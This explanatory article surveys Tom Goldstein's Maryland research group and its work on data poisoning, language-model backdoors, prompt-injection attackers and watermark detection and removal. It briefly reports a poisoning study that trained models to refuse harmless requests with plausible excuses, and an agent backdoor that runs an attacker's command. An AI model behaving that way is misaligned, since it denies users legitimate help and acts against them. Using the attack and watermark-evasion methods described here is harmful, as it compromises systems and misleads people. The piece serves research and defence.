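# Tom Goldstein's research group at Maryland and its influence on machine learning security

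## Who belongs to the group and where its members went

Tom Goldstein is a professor of computer science at the University of Maryland, College Park. He and his students work on machine learning, in which software learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Since about 2018, a good part of their work has concerned security, or how such software behaves when someone tries to make it fail. They have shown how an attacker can plant errors in a model by altering a few of its training examples. They have also designed hidden marks that let software recognise machine-made text and images, and have attacked and defended chatbots. Two of the people who did this work now have their own research groups, and others have continued it at other universities.

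### From optimization to security

Goldstein took his doctorate in applied mathematics at UCLA in 2010 and held postdoctoral posts at Rice and Stanford, according to *Thomas Goldstein*, his profile at Maryland's Institute for Advanced Computer Studies. The profile still lists his field as large-scale optimization, with uses in MRI and CT scanning. Optimization means finding the values that make a chosen quantity as small as possible. It is relevant to security because training a neural network is an optimization problem (adjusting the network's internal numbers until its errors are small), and so is a typical attack on one (finding the smallest change to the data that produces the error the attacker wants).

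ML Anthology's *Goldstein, Tom*, a list of his machine learning papers with 161 entries, shows the change of direction. The number of papers is lower because the list counts workshop versions separately. Most of the entries from 2015 to 2017 are about optimization, and five of them have ADMM, a method that breaks a large problem into smaller ones, in the title. *Poison Frogs!*, from 2018, is about corrupting training data. All three entries for 2019 are about attacks or defenses against them.

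Security never became the group's only subject, though. Of the eighteen entries for 2025, about six deal with attacks, watermarks or models that memorise their training data. The rest cover subjects such as video captioning errors, 3D scene rendering and how performance grows with model size. One of them presents a recurrent-depth language model, which passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly, so it does part of its reasoning before it produces any words.

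The funding is also mixed. Goldstein and his colleague Abhinav Shrivastava won $3.1 million from DARPA, the US military's research agency, to work on safeguards against deception attacks on machine learning, and Goldstein leads a $7 million project for the Department of Energy to help programmers write software for supercomputers. The Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS), where he is a lead faculty member, reports both projects on its news pages. He also directs the university's Center for Machine Learning. The University of Maryland's *Tom Goldstein* lists honours including a Sloan Fellowship, a DARPA Young Faculty Award and the DiPrima Prize of SIAM, the society for applied mathematics.

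### What an attacker can do, and when

During training, software adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the model does well on a large set of examples. During use, the parameters normally stay fixed and the model responds to new inputs. An attacker can interfere at either stage. Data poisoning changes part of the training data to control how the trained model behaves. An adversarial example is an input to a trained model, altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong. For example, pixel changes too faint for a person to notice can make a model label a photograph of a dog as a bird.

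Language models take in and produce text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To write, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, chooses one, and repeats the process. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced the group's best-known watermark, which makes a randomly selected set of tokens slightly more likely when the model chooses.

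Whether an attack matters in practice depends on its threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, wants and can change. The attacker knows the model's parameters in a white-box attack, but has to learn from the model's responses in a black-box attack, where the parameters are unknown.

A full threat model needs more detail than those two labels. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained a model at OpenAI to find prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone. Their attacker may alter one tool response, such as a search result, or a few unprivileged files. It usually sees the user's latest message and may query the target a limited number of times. Its goals include stealing simulated private data and deleting a directory. Wallace and colleagues call this black-box access, but they often give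 the attacker the probabilities that the target assigned to its tokens, which many outsiders attacking a commercial chatbot would not have. Because "black-box" covers a range of conditions, two success rates under that label may not be comparable.

### The people

Micah Goldblum earned his doctorate in mathematics at Maryland, working with Goldstein and the mathematician Wojciech Czaja, according to Columbia University's *Micah I Goldblum*. His September 2025 CV, *Micah Goldblum*, lists the doctorate from 2014 to 2020, a postdoctoral post at New York University from 2021 to 2024, and an assistant professorship in electrical engineering at Columbia from July 2024.

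Much of his security work has been on training data. He and Avi Schwarzschild jointly led a 2021 benchmark for poisoning attacks, and he was first author of a 2022 survey of the area. He also worked on LowKey (2021), which uses the idea of adversarial examples to protect people in photographs by altering the images so that facial-recognition systems have trouble with them.

Goldblum's research at Columbia extends beyond security to AI safety, automated data science, ways of training and running large models, and a mathematical account of why they work. He won an outstanding paper award at the ICML conference in 2022 for a paper on Bayesian model selection, which Goldstein did not co-author. The two still write together, and in one recent preprint they argue that simple attacks already work against commercial AI agents.

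Jonas Geiping began writing with Goldstein's students before joining the group, while he was at the University of Siegen in Germany. In 2019 he, Goldblum, Schwarzschild, Goldstein and Michael Moeller of Siegen posted *Truth or Backpropaganda?*, an early collaboration that tested common beliefs about deep learning. He then led *Witches' Brew* (2021), one of the group's main poisoning papers, and came to Maryland as a postdoc.

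He also worked with Liam Fowl and others on attacks against federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model by sending in updates instead of their data, to protect privacy. The attacks recovered private user data from the updates, in some cases by having a malicious server modify the model first.

Geiping now leads a joint group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, both in Germany, according to the institutes' undated pages. His research there stays close to the Maryland subjects, covering the principles of data poisoning, watermarks for generative models, privacy in federated learning, and attacks on language models. He also asks whether language models can ever be safe and how to define safety for them. The other half of his research is on efficiency, including how to train strong models with little computing power and whether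 making a model more efficient to run also makes it less safe.

Avi Schwarzschild finished his doctorate in applied mathematics and scientific computation in 2023, with Goldstein as his adviser. He spent part of his last year as a researcher at the company Arthur AI. Although he has written security papers, his thesis, which dblp lists as *Deep Thinking Systems*, is about recurrent networks that learn from easy problems and then solve harder ones, a theme close to that of the 2025 recurrent-depth model. Around spring 2024, his website described him as a postdoc at Carnegie Mellon University under Zico Kolter. Postdocs are usually short, so he may have left since. He and Kolter were still publishing together in October 2025, on why a string of text that breaks one language model often breaks another, but a joint paper doesn't establish where either of them works.

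John Kirchenbauer was a research engineer at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute before he joined Goldstein's lab, according to University of Maryland's *John Kirchenbauer*. He and Geiping were joint first authors of the 2023 text watermarking paper, which won an outstanding paper award at ICML that year, according to Kirchenbauer's own page. He defended his dissertation in spring 2026. As Kirchenbauer (2026) summarised it in *PhD Defense*, the thesis begins with watermarking, moves on to how language models memorise their training data, and ends by joining the two topics. Kirchenbauer argued that if authors or model providers watermark selected text in advance, it becomes easier to find out later whether somebody trained a model on it.

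Yuxin Wen, another of Goldstein's doctoral students, defended in November 2025. Wen (2025), in *PhD Defense*, brought together four lines of work:

- Tree-Ring, a watermark for generated images;
- PEZ, a method for discovering prompts automatically, including ones that get past a model's safeguards;
- RL-Hammer, which uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to teach one model to write prompt injections against others;
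- a way to detect and reduce the copying of training images by image generators.

*GPT-Red*, published eight months later, also lists a Yuxin Wen among its OpenAI authors. It also uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker to write prompt injections, so this is probably the same person.

Neel Jain started his doctorate in September 2021 after working as a data scientist at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton (Jain, *Neel Jain*). He is first author of *Baseline Defenses* (2023), which tested simple protections against attacks on chatbots, and he later worked on controlling how readily a model refuses requests. As of October 2025, the date of the latest information on him, he was still a Maryland student and had been in a residence programme at Mozilla.ai since June of that year, with Goldstein as one of his two advisers there (Jain, *Neel CV*).

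Four earlier members did much of the group's first work on poisoning. Ali Shafahi, who already had a doctorate in civil engineering, was first author of *Poison Frogs!*. Ronny Huang, a physicist from MIT, led *MetaPoison* (2020). Chen Zhu led a 2019 paper on poisons that carry over from one network to another, and Liam Fowl worked on most of the later poisoning papers.

The University of Maryland's list of lab members shows Zhu working at the chip company Nvidia and gives no employer for the other three. The list is out of date (it still shows Goldblum at New York University, where he left his post in June 2024), but it gives a fair idea of where people went first. It names an employer for thirteen former members. Ten had gone to companies, including Google, Apple, Amazon and Tesla, while Goldblum, Geiping and Schwarzschild held academic posts.

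### Advice, co-authorship and influence

Not all of these people's work can be credited to one laboratory, although the author lists can suggest otherwise. All six researchers described above signed *Baseline Defenses* along with Goldstein, but by then Goldblum had been in New York for two years and Schwarzschild had finished his degree. Geiping had never been Goldstein's student, and he went on publishing with the group from Tübingen. *Privacy Backdoors* (Wen, Marchyok and colleagues, 2024) lists both him and Goldstein as authors, along with Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who was never a member of the group.

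Goldstein has written papers with far more people than he has advised, and some of those connections are weak. *GPT-Red* has eighteen authors, and four of them (Wen, Nikhil Kandpal, Sicheng Zhu and Chuan Guo) have also published with Goldstein, assuming that the matching names belong to the same people. But Kandpal's connection is a 2025 dataset paper with 27 authors, which doesn't show that the ideas in *GPT-Red* came from Maryland. Wen's connection would be stronger evidence, since he had already built a smaller system of the same kind as a student.

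Influence is a separate matter, because researchers can adopt a method without having met the people who invented it. The best evidence of influence is that outsiders build on the method or test their own work against it, or that a company or standards body uses it in a product or an official standard.

Some of these signs are stronger evidence of influence than others. Researchers often test against a method because its code is public and easy to run, so a defence can be influential as a benchmark even if everyone breaks it. Adoption in a product is stronger evidence, since it costs money and exposes the method to real users, but companies rarely disclose where their techniques came from. Citation counts don't separate these kinds of influence. Jain's CV lists more than 500 citations for *Baseline Defenses*, any of which could come from a paper that extends the defences, defeats them, or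 mentions them in passing.

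## Data poisoning: from one altered image to a common test

The simplest way to poison an image classifier is to train it on a picture with the wrong label. If an attacker adds a photograph of a particular fish to the training data and labels it "dog", a large network will usually memorise the error. But people check the labels in many datasets, and they would easily notice a fish labelled "dog". In clean-label poisoning, every altered example still looks correctly labelled to a person. The attacker doesn't need to control the labels and can leave the images on the web for a program that collects training data to find.

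Adversarial examples and backdoors, by contrast, both require access to the input that the finished model will see. A backdoor is a behaviour planted during training that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, so someone has to put the trigger there. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email. The retailer can't edit the competitor's messages, but can email people inside an organisation and wait for its filter to train on those emails.

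### Feature collision

The second-to-last layer of an image classifier produces a list of numbers, called features, that describe a picture's content more than its exact pixels. The last layer separates the classes with a flat boundary in feature space. Two pictures that look nothing alike to a person can have almost the same features, and the attack in *Poison Frogs!* depends on this.

The attacker picks a target image t, say a fish, and a base image b from the class that the fish should end up in, say a dog. The poison is the image x that minimises

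‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

where f(x) stands for the features of x. The first term is small when the poison's features nearly coincide with the target's, which is why the method is known as feature collision. The second term is small when the poison's pixels stay close to the base image, so that a person still sees a dog and labels it "dog". The number β sets how much the second term counts. To find x, the algorithm changes the pixels slightly to bring the features closer to the target's, pulls the pixels part of the way back towards the base, and repeats. This is forward-backward splitting, an optimization technique on which Goldstein had co-written a guide in 2014.

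The attack takes effect when someone retrains the last layer on data that include the poison. Before retraining, the poison lies among the fish in feature space, and the network would classify it as a fish. Because its label is "dog", training shifts the boundary until the poison is on the dog side. The target lies at almost the same point but isn't in the training data, so no label keeps it on the fish side, and it ends up on the dog side too. Shafahi and colleagues found that the boundary rotated by 23 degrees on average.

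They tested this in transfer learning, reusing a trained network and retraining only its last layer. The training set had 900 images of dogs, 900 of fish and one poisoned image. The attack succeeded in all 1,099 trials, each with a different test image as the target. An earlier method, by Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang, had succeeded 57% of the time on the same task. Poisoning lowered accuracy on other images by an average of only 0.2 percentage points, from 99.5%, so a routine accuracy check would probably have missed the attack.

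The perfect score was partly due to the set-up. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and was trained on only 1,801 examples, so it could fit every example exactly, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues pointed this out and said that 100% isn't generally possible. Their attack was also white-box, though it didn't require knowledge of the rest of the training data. White-box access is fairly realistic to assume for transfer learning, since many developers start from the same few public networks.

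### When every layer can change

The attack is much harder when the victim retrains all the layers. If the early layers are frozen, each image keeps its features, and the network can fit the poison only by moving the decision boundary. If the early layers can change, the network can instead learn features that place the poison back among the other images with its label. The target then stays where it was, on the correct side of the boundary. The poison exploits a flaw in how the network computes features, and retraining on the poison corrects that flaw.

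This is what happened when Shafahi and colleagues tried a single poisoned frog on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. The boundary hardly turned, and the target airplane remained an airplane. To get around the problem, they made about 50 poisons from different base images and laid a faint copy of the target over each, so that the poisons and the target shared features that the network could not easily separate. (They called the overlay a watermark, but it is unrelated to the group's later watermarks for generated text and images.)

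With 50 poisons, the network labelled a chosen bird as a dog in about 60% of trials. For airplanes and frogs, the success rate was 53% with randomly chosen airplanes and 70% with those the network had been least sure about. These networks still started from pre-trained parameters. Feature collision was much harder against networks trained from scratch, where all the parameters start from random values.

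### From collisions to gradients

Feature collision also works poorly when the attacker doesn't know which network the victim will use, because features that coincide in one network may be far apart in another. Chen Zhu's convex polytope attack (2019) tolerates more error by placing several poisons around the target in feature space, so that the target's features are a weighted average of theirs, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. If all the poisons lie on one side of a flat boundary, the target does too, so the poisons can be some distance from the target as long as they enclose it.

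Training from scratch called for a different approach, because the poisons affect the final network through thousands of small steps. Calculating exactly how each pixel affects the outcome would require tracing its effect back through the whole training run, which is impractical for a deep network. MetaPoison (2020) instead simulates two training steps and calculates how the pixels should change to move the network toward the mistake the attacker wants. It averages the result over 24 networks at different stages of training.

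MetaPoison was the first attack of this kind to work on networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, but it required a lot of computation. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) estimated that crafting one set of poisons took as much computation as 8,893 passes through the training data.

Their own method, gradient matching, avoids the simulation. A gradient records how the network's error on some example would change if each parameter moved slightly, and training uses it to move the parameters in the direction that reduces the error. If the attacker could insert the target with the wrong label, its gradient, g_t, would push the network towards the mistake. Clean-label poisoning rules this out. But the attacker can alter other, correctly labelled images until their combined gradient, g_p, points the same way. The method does this by minimising

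1 − (g_t · g_p) / (‖g_t‖ ‖g_p‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so the whole expression is zero when they point in the same direction. When they do, a training step that reduces the error on the poisons also brings the network closer to misclassifying the target.

The gradients cover the parameters of every layer, so the method doesn't need frozen features, but it relies on the gradients staying aligned as the parameters change. Geiping and colleagues proved that if the gradients stay aligned and the training steps are small enough, every step makes the wrong answer for the target more likely. The attacker aligns them for only one set of parameters, taken from an already trained network, so the alignment isn't guaranteed to carry over to a new network. It stayed positive, though, throughout the poisoned training run that the researchers measured.

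Randomly cropping and flipping training images, as developers usually do, also weakened the attack. This alone cut the success rate on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 32.5%. The rate rose to 91% when the attacker applied similar random changes while crafting the poisoned images.

The method required little enough computing that Geiping and colleagues could try it on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs. They altered 0.05% of the images, changing no pixel value by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Networks trained from scratch on the altered dataset misclassified the target 80% of the time. Poisoning ImageNet took less than four hours on a graphics processor, compared with an estimated 500 days or more for MetaPoison.

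A black-box test on Google's Cloud AutoML service was less convincing. Even with larger pixel changes, the wrong label came first in only one of five runs, although it was among the service's top five predictions in all of them. Defences that filter out unusual training images did little better than chance. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the effect of any one example, helped, but pushing the attack's success rate below 15% reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 20 points.

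### The group tests its own attacks

By 2020 there were many poisoning attacks with high reported success rates, but no good way to compare them. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) re-created the original tests of four attacks, two of them from Goldstein's group, and then changed the conditions one at a time. In the re-created tests, feature collision succeeded 92% of the time and the convex polytope attack 88%. With random crops and flips, those rates fell to 51% and 19%.

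Several other conditions had made the attacks look more effective than they were. In the tests described as transfer learning, the retraining images overlapped with the original training images. Success varied a lot with the pair of classes, but feature collision had been tested mostly on frogs and airplanes, and the convex polytope attack only on frogs and ships. Both had been tested on networks trained with Adam, an optimization method that made networks easier to poison than the more common SGD did. Some of the "clean" images were also visibly altered. Schwarzschild and colleagues show a poisoned cat that is no longer recognisable as a cat.

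The attacks also depended on the exact target image. When the researchers flipped that image from left to right, feature collision worked only 7% of the time. This is a serious problem for an attacker who wants to hide a physical object, such as a car, from a camera that may see it from any angle.

Their common test removes most of these advantages. It uses random targets and base images, limits pixel changes to 8 out of 255, and averages results over 100 trials. For transfer learning on CIFAR-10, the network first learns from a separate dataset, and the attacker then poisons 25 of the 2,500 images used for retraining. For training from scratch, the attacker poisons 500 images. The test also included Bullseye Polytope, which Hojjat Aghakhani and other researchers outside the group developed from the convex polytope idea.

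| Attack | Transfer, white-box | Transfer, black-box | From scratch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.33% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.67% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.33% |
| Witches' Brew | not tested | not tested | 26% |

No attack reached a 10% success rate in the black-box transfer test, and only Witches' Brew did much damage to networks trained from scratch. Its 26% success rate there is an average over three network designs. When Geiping and colleagues ran the same test, poisons crafted on a ResNet-18 network succeeded 45% of the time against another ResNet-18 but only 8% of the time against a VGG11. Crafting the poisons on a mixture of all three designs raised the average to 41%. The ranking changed on TinyImageNet, a larger set of images, where Bullseye Polytope reached 44% from scratch and Witches' Brew 32%.

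Schwarzschild and colleagues also criticised the usual measure of an attacker's effort, the percentage of the training data that the attacker alters. When they kept this percentage at 1% and changed the size of the dataset, success rates didn't consistently rise or fall. So two attacks that each poison 1% of the data aren't comparable unless the datasets are about the same size.

### Poisoned instructions and leaking models

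With language models, attackers could also target instruction tuning, in which developers train a model on example requests and good answers. This stage uses far less data than the original training, often only tens of thousands of examples, so a modest number of bad ones can affect the model. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (Shu et al., 2023), a paper from Maryland, Wisconsin and Google DeepMind, applied the clean-label idea to this stage.

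An open-ended request has no single correct answer, so the researchers redefined "clean" to mean that each poisoned answer had to be fluent, grammatical and a real response to the request. The attacker has another language model write these answers with a hidden purpose. In one experiment, the purpose was to make the trained model mention a brand name in its replies, and in the other, to make it refuse harmless requests with plausible excuses. The researchers poisoned between 1% and 10% of the training examples and found that larger models were more vulnerable to some of these behaviours.

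The threat model, in which the attacker can add plausible examples but can't touch the victim's model, carried over from the image work to language models. The mathematics did not, since a language model can write a convincing poison without matching features or gradients. Others working on the problem still knew of the older methods. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) cites a paper by Geiping, Fowl, Taylor and Goldstein, evidently MetaPoison.

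*Privacy Backdoors*, from 2024, describes an attack with a different aim, which is to find out what is in someone else's training data. The attacker publishes a pre-trained model with altered parameters. A victim downloads it, trains it further on private data and offers the result as an online service. The attacker then queries the service to work out whether a particular record was in the private data. Despite the name, the attacker does not need to put a trigger in the input, because the victim's own training causes the leak.

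The attack makes records in the victim's data easier to distinguish from other records. For image models, Wen and colleagues raised the model's error on the records of interest in advance, so that it would drop sharply for any record in the victim's data. This worked less well on language models, so they instead made those models memorise the records first. Further training then reinforces the model's memory of the records in the victim's data, while its memory of the others fades.

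In one test with personal details, poisoning the model raised the share of training records an attacker could identify from 4.9% to 87.4%, with 1% of unused records wrongly flagged. The language model was small, with 125 million parameters, and each record appeared ten times in the victim's data. The attacker also needs the records, or good guesses at them, in advance. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) describes a more ambitious attack that tries to extract the secret itself. Like the objective for image models in *Privacy Backdoors*, its training objective keeps the error low on ordinary data and raises it on chosen examples, which here are near misses of the secret.

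### How many documents are enough

The most prominent recent result on poisoning came from outside the group. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, planting a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor worked with 250 poisoned documents at every model size, but not with 100. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

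Schwarzschild and colleagues had shown that a fixed percentage of poisoned data doesn't predict whether an attack succeeds, but they hadn't found a measure that does. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents does, at least for the simple behaviours they tried. They cite no paper by Goldstein's group, and their method is much cruder than the group's because each poisoned document contains a long run of random tokens that any reader would notice. Their backdoors did not survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant.

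Newer work complicates both findings. According to *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), a model's sensitivity to poison depends on how far its training has progressed as well as on its size, so the number of documents needed to poison a model may not always be fixed. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that survived post-training and made an agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. In the most effective version, the largest model (4 billion parameters) ran the command at least once in 32 tries on about 93% of the test prompts. Smaller models did so less often.

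That required poisoning 0.1% of the training text, more than 200 times the amount of poisoned text Souly and colleagues needed to make a model produce gibberish. In a single run with only 2,500 poisoned documents and a less effective trigger, the backdoor worked on 1.4% of prompts. Hu and colleagues cite Shu's paper in a list of attacks on later training stages, but their own design draws on other research.

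Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) applied gradient matching to language models in *Winter Soldier*, to help a dataset's owner prove that someone had trained a model on the data. The owner picks a secret prompt and response, then crafts texts whose gradient points the same way as that pair's. A model trained on these texts tends to answer the prompt with the response, even though the pair never appears in its training data. Words can't be changed slightly, as pixels can, so the method adjusts the probability of each token at each position and then samples a text.

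The attack worked with less than 0.005% of the training tokens poisoned, but the poisoned texts were nonsense, and an ordinary quality filter caught all of them. The formula is essentially the one in *Witches' Brew*, but Bouaziz and colleagues credit their own earlier work on images and cite nothing by Goldstein's group, so any debt to the group is indirect.

Researchers and NIST, the US standards agency, have tried to organise this research. Goldblum's 2022 survey, *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, covers poisoning, backdoors and defences. NIST published a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning in 2025. Natanzi and Tang treat the taxonomy as a source of practical vocabulary and check their own classification against it in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026).

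Natanzi and Tang classify poisoned instruction data under post-training and tampered model parameters under the supply chain, so the attacks in Shu's paper and in *Privacy Backdoors* fall under different headings. They recommend auditing the data to defend against the first, and measures such as signed model files to defend against the second. A signature would show that nobody had altered a model since its release, but it would not protect against a publisher who had built in the privacy backdoor from the start.

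## Watermarks and the detection of machine-written text

In January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT appeared, Kirchenbauer and colleagues published a way to watermark a language model's text through its choice of words. The method doesn't require retraining the model, and their test can detect the watermark without access to the model. A digital signature can show who released a model file, but it doesn't survive when somebody copies a paragraph of the model's output into an email, so any lasting evidence of the text's origin has to be in the wording.

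### The green list

A language model's probabilities for the next token start out as scores, which a standard formula converts. The watermark changes the scores just before that conversion. For each new token, the software takes four steps:

1. It runs the preceding token through a hash function, which produces a number that looks random but is always the same for the same token.
2. It uses that number as the seed for a random split of the vocabulary. A fraction γ of the tokens go on the green list and the rest on the red list.
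3. It adds a constant, δ, to the score of every green token.
4. It converts the scores to probabilities and samples a token as usual.

Adding δ multiplies a green token's weight by e^δ, which is about 7.4 when δ is 2. With γ at 0.25, the green share would rise from 25% to 71% if all tokens started out equally likely. It rises less in real text, where the model usually has only a few good candidates.

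Anyone who knows the hash function and γ can rebuild the green list at each position from the text alone. The detector counts the green tokens, G, among the T tokens it examines, and calculates

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would give, and the denominator is the typical size of chance variation. With γ = 0.25, an unmarked passage of 200 tokens should have about 50 green tokens, give or take 6. If the detector finds 80, z is 30/6.12, or about 4.9, and the chance of an unmarked text scoring that high is roughly one in two million. Kirchenbauer and colleagues mostly used a z threshold of 4, for which the theoretical false positive rate (the share of human texts wrongly reported as machine-made) is 3 in 100,000.

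The calculation treats the tokens as independent, but repetition breaks that assumption. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written article that uses the full name thirty times has thirty green tokens because of a single random assignment. Counting each repeated pair of tokens only once corrects for this.

### Predictable text

The researchers first described a stricter version that bans red tokens. It needs only 16 tokens to reach the detection threshold, but if "Obama" is red after "Barack", the model can't write the name. With the softer rule, a word that had a 99.9% chance still has at least a 99.3% chance when it is red and δ is 2. The text stays correct, but that position provides almost no evidence of a watermark, because the model would have written "Obama" either way. Computer code, quotations and formulas contain many such positions.

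To measure detection, Kirchenbauer and colleagues had OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, continue news-like web pages for about 200 tokens. Each row below covers about 500 texts and uses a detection threshold of 4.

| Bias δ | Green fraction γ | Watermarked texts detected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 76.7% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 72.9% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 98.4% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 99.4% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 99.6% |
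| 5 | 0.25 | 100% |

The detector flagged no human text in any of these runs, but 500 texts are far too few to confirm a false positive rate of 3 in 100,000, which rests on statistical theory. The watermarked texts it missed were mostly predictable ones. With δ at 2 and γ at 0.5, it caught every text in the least predictable three quarters. The misses included a passage that the model had apparently memorised and a sports report full of dates and times in a fixed format.

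The watermark's effect on text quality is harder to measure. The researchers used perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts the text, and calculated it with a larger model. A stronger bias generally raised perplexity. The increase was very small when the software tracked eight candidate continuations and chose the best overall, and the average z then passed 5 within 35 tokens. The researchers also proved that the watermark raises expected perplexity by at most a factor of 1 + (e^δ − 1)γ, but at common settings this is about 2.6, too loose a limit to be very reassuring. Perplexity is also a rough measure of writing quality, since dull, repetitive text scores well on it.

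*Mark My Words* (2023), a benchmark of several watermarking methods, found similar results for Llama 2, a stronger model. Existing watermarks were detectable in under 100 tokens of its prose, with minimal loss of quality, but they worked less well on code.

### What rewriting does to the signal

Light editing doesn't remove the watermark from a long text. In a 1,000-token text made with the strict version, an attacker who knows the green lists and changes 200 tokens in the most damaging way still leaves a z-score of about 6.3. Paraphrasing is a bigger threat, because another language model can rewrite nearly every sentence at once. The original paper assumed that any such model would be much weaker than the watermarked one, since an attacker with an equally good model could use it to write the text. This assumption was more plausible in January 2023, before capable models were free to download.

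Five months later, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues tested stronger attacks in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023). They used GPT-3.5 and Dipper, a model built for paraphrasing, to rewrite watermarked passages. They also asked 14 graduate students to remove the watermark from passages while keeping the meaning and length, and offered $100 gift certificates to the best three. None of the attackers had access to the hashing scheme.

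The students' paraphrases weakened the watermark more than the machа paraphrases did. Even so, the detector found the watermark in the students' versions after about 800 tokens on average, at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. For the machine paraphrases, the researchers reported an AUC that stayed above 0.85 with 200 tokens and above 0.9 with 600. AUC is the chance that a random watermarked text scores higher than a random human one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

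The watermark survives because people and models reuse phrases when they paraphrase, and each reused phrase carries its green tokens along. If green tokens remain more common than chance by a proportion ε, the text length needed to reach a given z is

T = z²(1 − γ) / (ε²γ)

If 30% of tokens are green after rewriting instead of the expected 25%, the relative excess ε is 0.2, and reaching a z-score of 4 takes 1,200 tokens. If the excess is half as large, it takes 4,800. Paraphrasing usually raises the amount of text needed without erasing the signal. But even 800 tokens, or around 600 words, is longer than most product reviews or social media posts.

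Mixing in human writing also makes a watermark harder to detect. When only a quarter of a 600-token document was watermarked, the AUC fell below 0.85. A modified test that searches for the stretch of text with the strongest watermark signal did much better on such documents. Storing all of a model's output and searching it for matches equalled or beat watermarking on paraphrased text but did worse on mixed documents.

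Figures from a commercial system are less encouraging. OpenAI announced its textGrain watermark in October 2026 and tested it on 400-token passages. According to Fan (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, swapping 10% of the words for synonyms cut detection from 92% to 66%, and swapping 25% cut it to 17%. The drop is steep for such light editing, but it doesn't contradict the 2023 study, which used a different method and different text lengths.

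Image watermarks are also vulnerable to deliberate attacks. Tree-Ring (2023), which Wen developed with Kirchenbauer, Geiping and Goldstein, hides a pattern in the random noise from which an image generator starts. Under ordinary distortions such as cropping, blurring and compression, its average AUC was about 0.98, compared with 0.85 for the best older method tested. But in the NeurIPS 2024 contest *Erasing the Invisible*, where teams tried to remove watermarks, the winners removed 95.7% of them with little visible damage to the images.

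### Whether detection is possible in principle

Soheil Feizi's group, also at Maryland, argued in 2023 that reliable detection may become impossible. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues proved that no detector can have an AUC higher than

½ + D − D²/2

Here D is the total variation distance between human and machine text, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two sources give to any set of texts. If the two sources never produce the same text, D is 1 and perfect detection is possible. If D is 0.2, the best possible AUC for a detector is 0.68.

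The formula is sound, but the pessimistic conclusion also assumes that D shrinks as models get better at imitating people and that the detector sees only a single passage of limited length. Chakraborty and colleagues, several of them also from Maryland, replied that D grows as the detector sees more text, so detection remains possible with a large enough sample unless the two sources are identical. A watermark also deliberately makes machine text differ from human text, however good the model is. The limit becomes relevant again when a model without a watermark rewrites the text.

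Binoculars, a detector that does not rely on watermarks, was published in 2024 by Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues at Maryland and elsewhere. It uses two related language models and divides the log-perplexity of a text under one model by their cross-perplexity, which measures how unlikely one model's predictions for the text are under the other. A low score suggests that a machine wrote the text. The division corrects for odd prompts, which produce odd text that a detector using perplexity alone would mistake for human writing. Hans and colleagues reported detecting more than 90% of ChatGPT samples at a false positive rate of 0.01%, without training on any ChatGPT text. Later in 2024, Dugan and colleagues tested Binoculars independently in the RAID benchmark, which covers 11 language models. It was among the stronger detectors at low false positive rates, but it lost much of its accuracy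 on some models when a setting penalized repeated words.

### Forgery

Someone who learns which tokens are green can also forge a watermark by writing text that the detector wrongly attributes to a company's model. A forged watermark on a defamatory or dangerous text could embarrass the company, and widespread forgery would make every positive result doubtful. Feizi's group raised this problem in the same 2023 paper. In a study that the European Commission (2026) published in May, one of the criteria for a reliable technique is how hard the mark is to learn and forge.

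The simplest defence is to add a secret key and choose each green list from several preceding tokens instead of one, which makes the lists much harder to learn. But this makes the watermark easier to damage, because changing one token also changes the lists for several later positions. If somebody replaces a quarter of the tokens at random, a scheme that uses one preceding token keeps about 56% of its positions intact, while one that uses four keeps about 24%. Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed a more complicated rule that picks one of several earlier tokens and uses it, together with the new token, to decide the colour. Changing one token then removes about one extra green token, however many earlier tokens the rule covers.

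### Distortion and SynthID-Text

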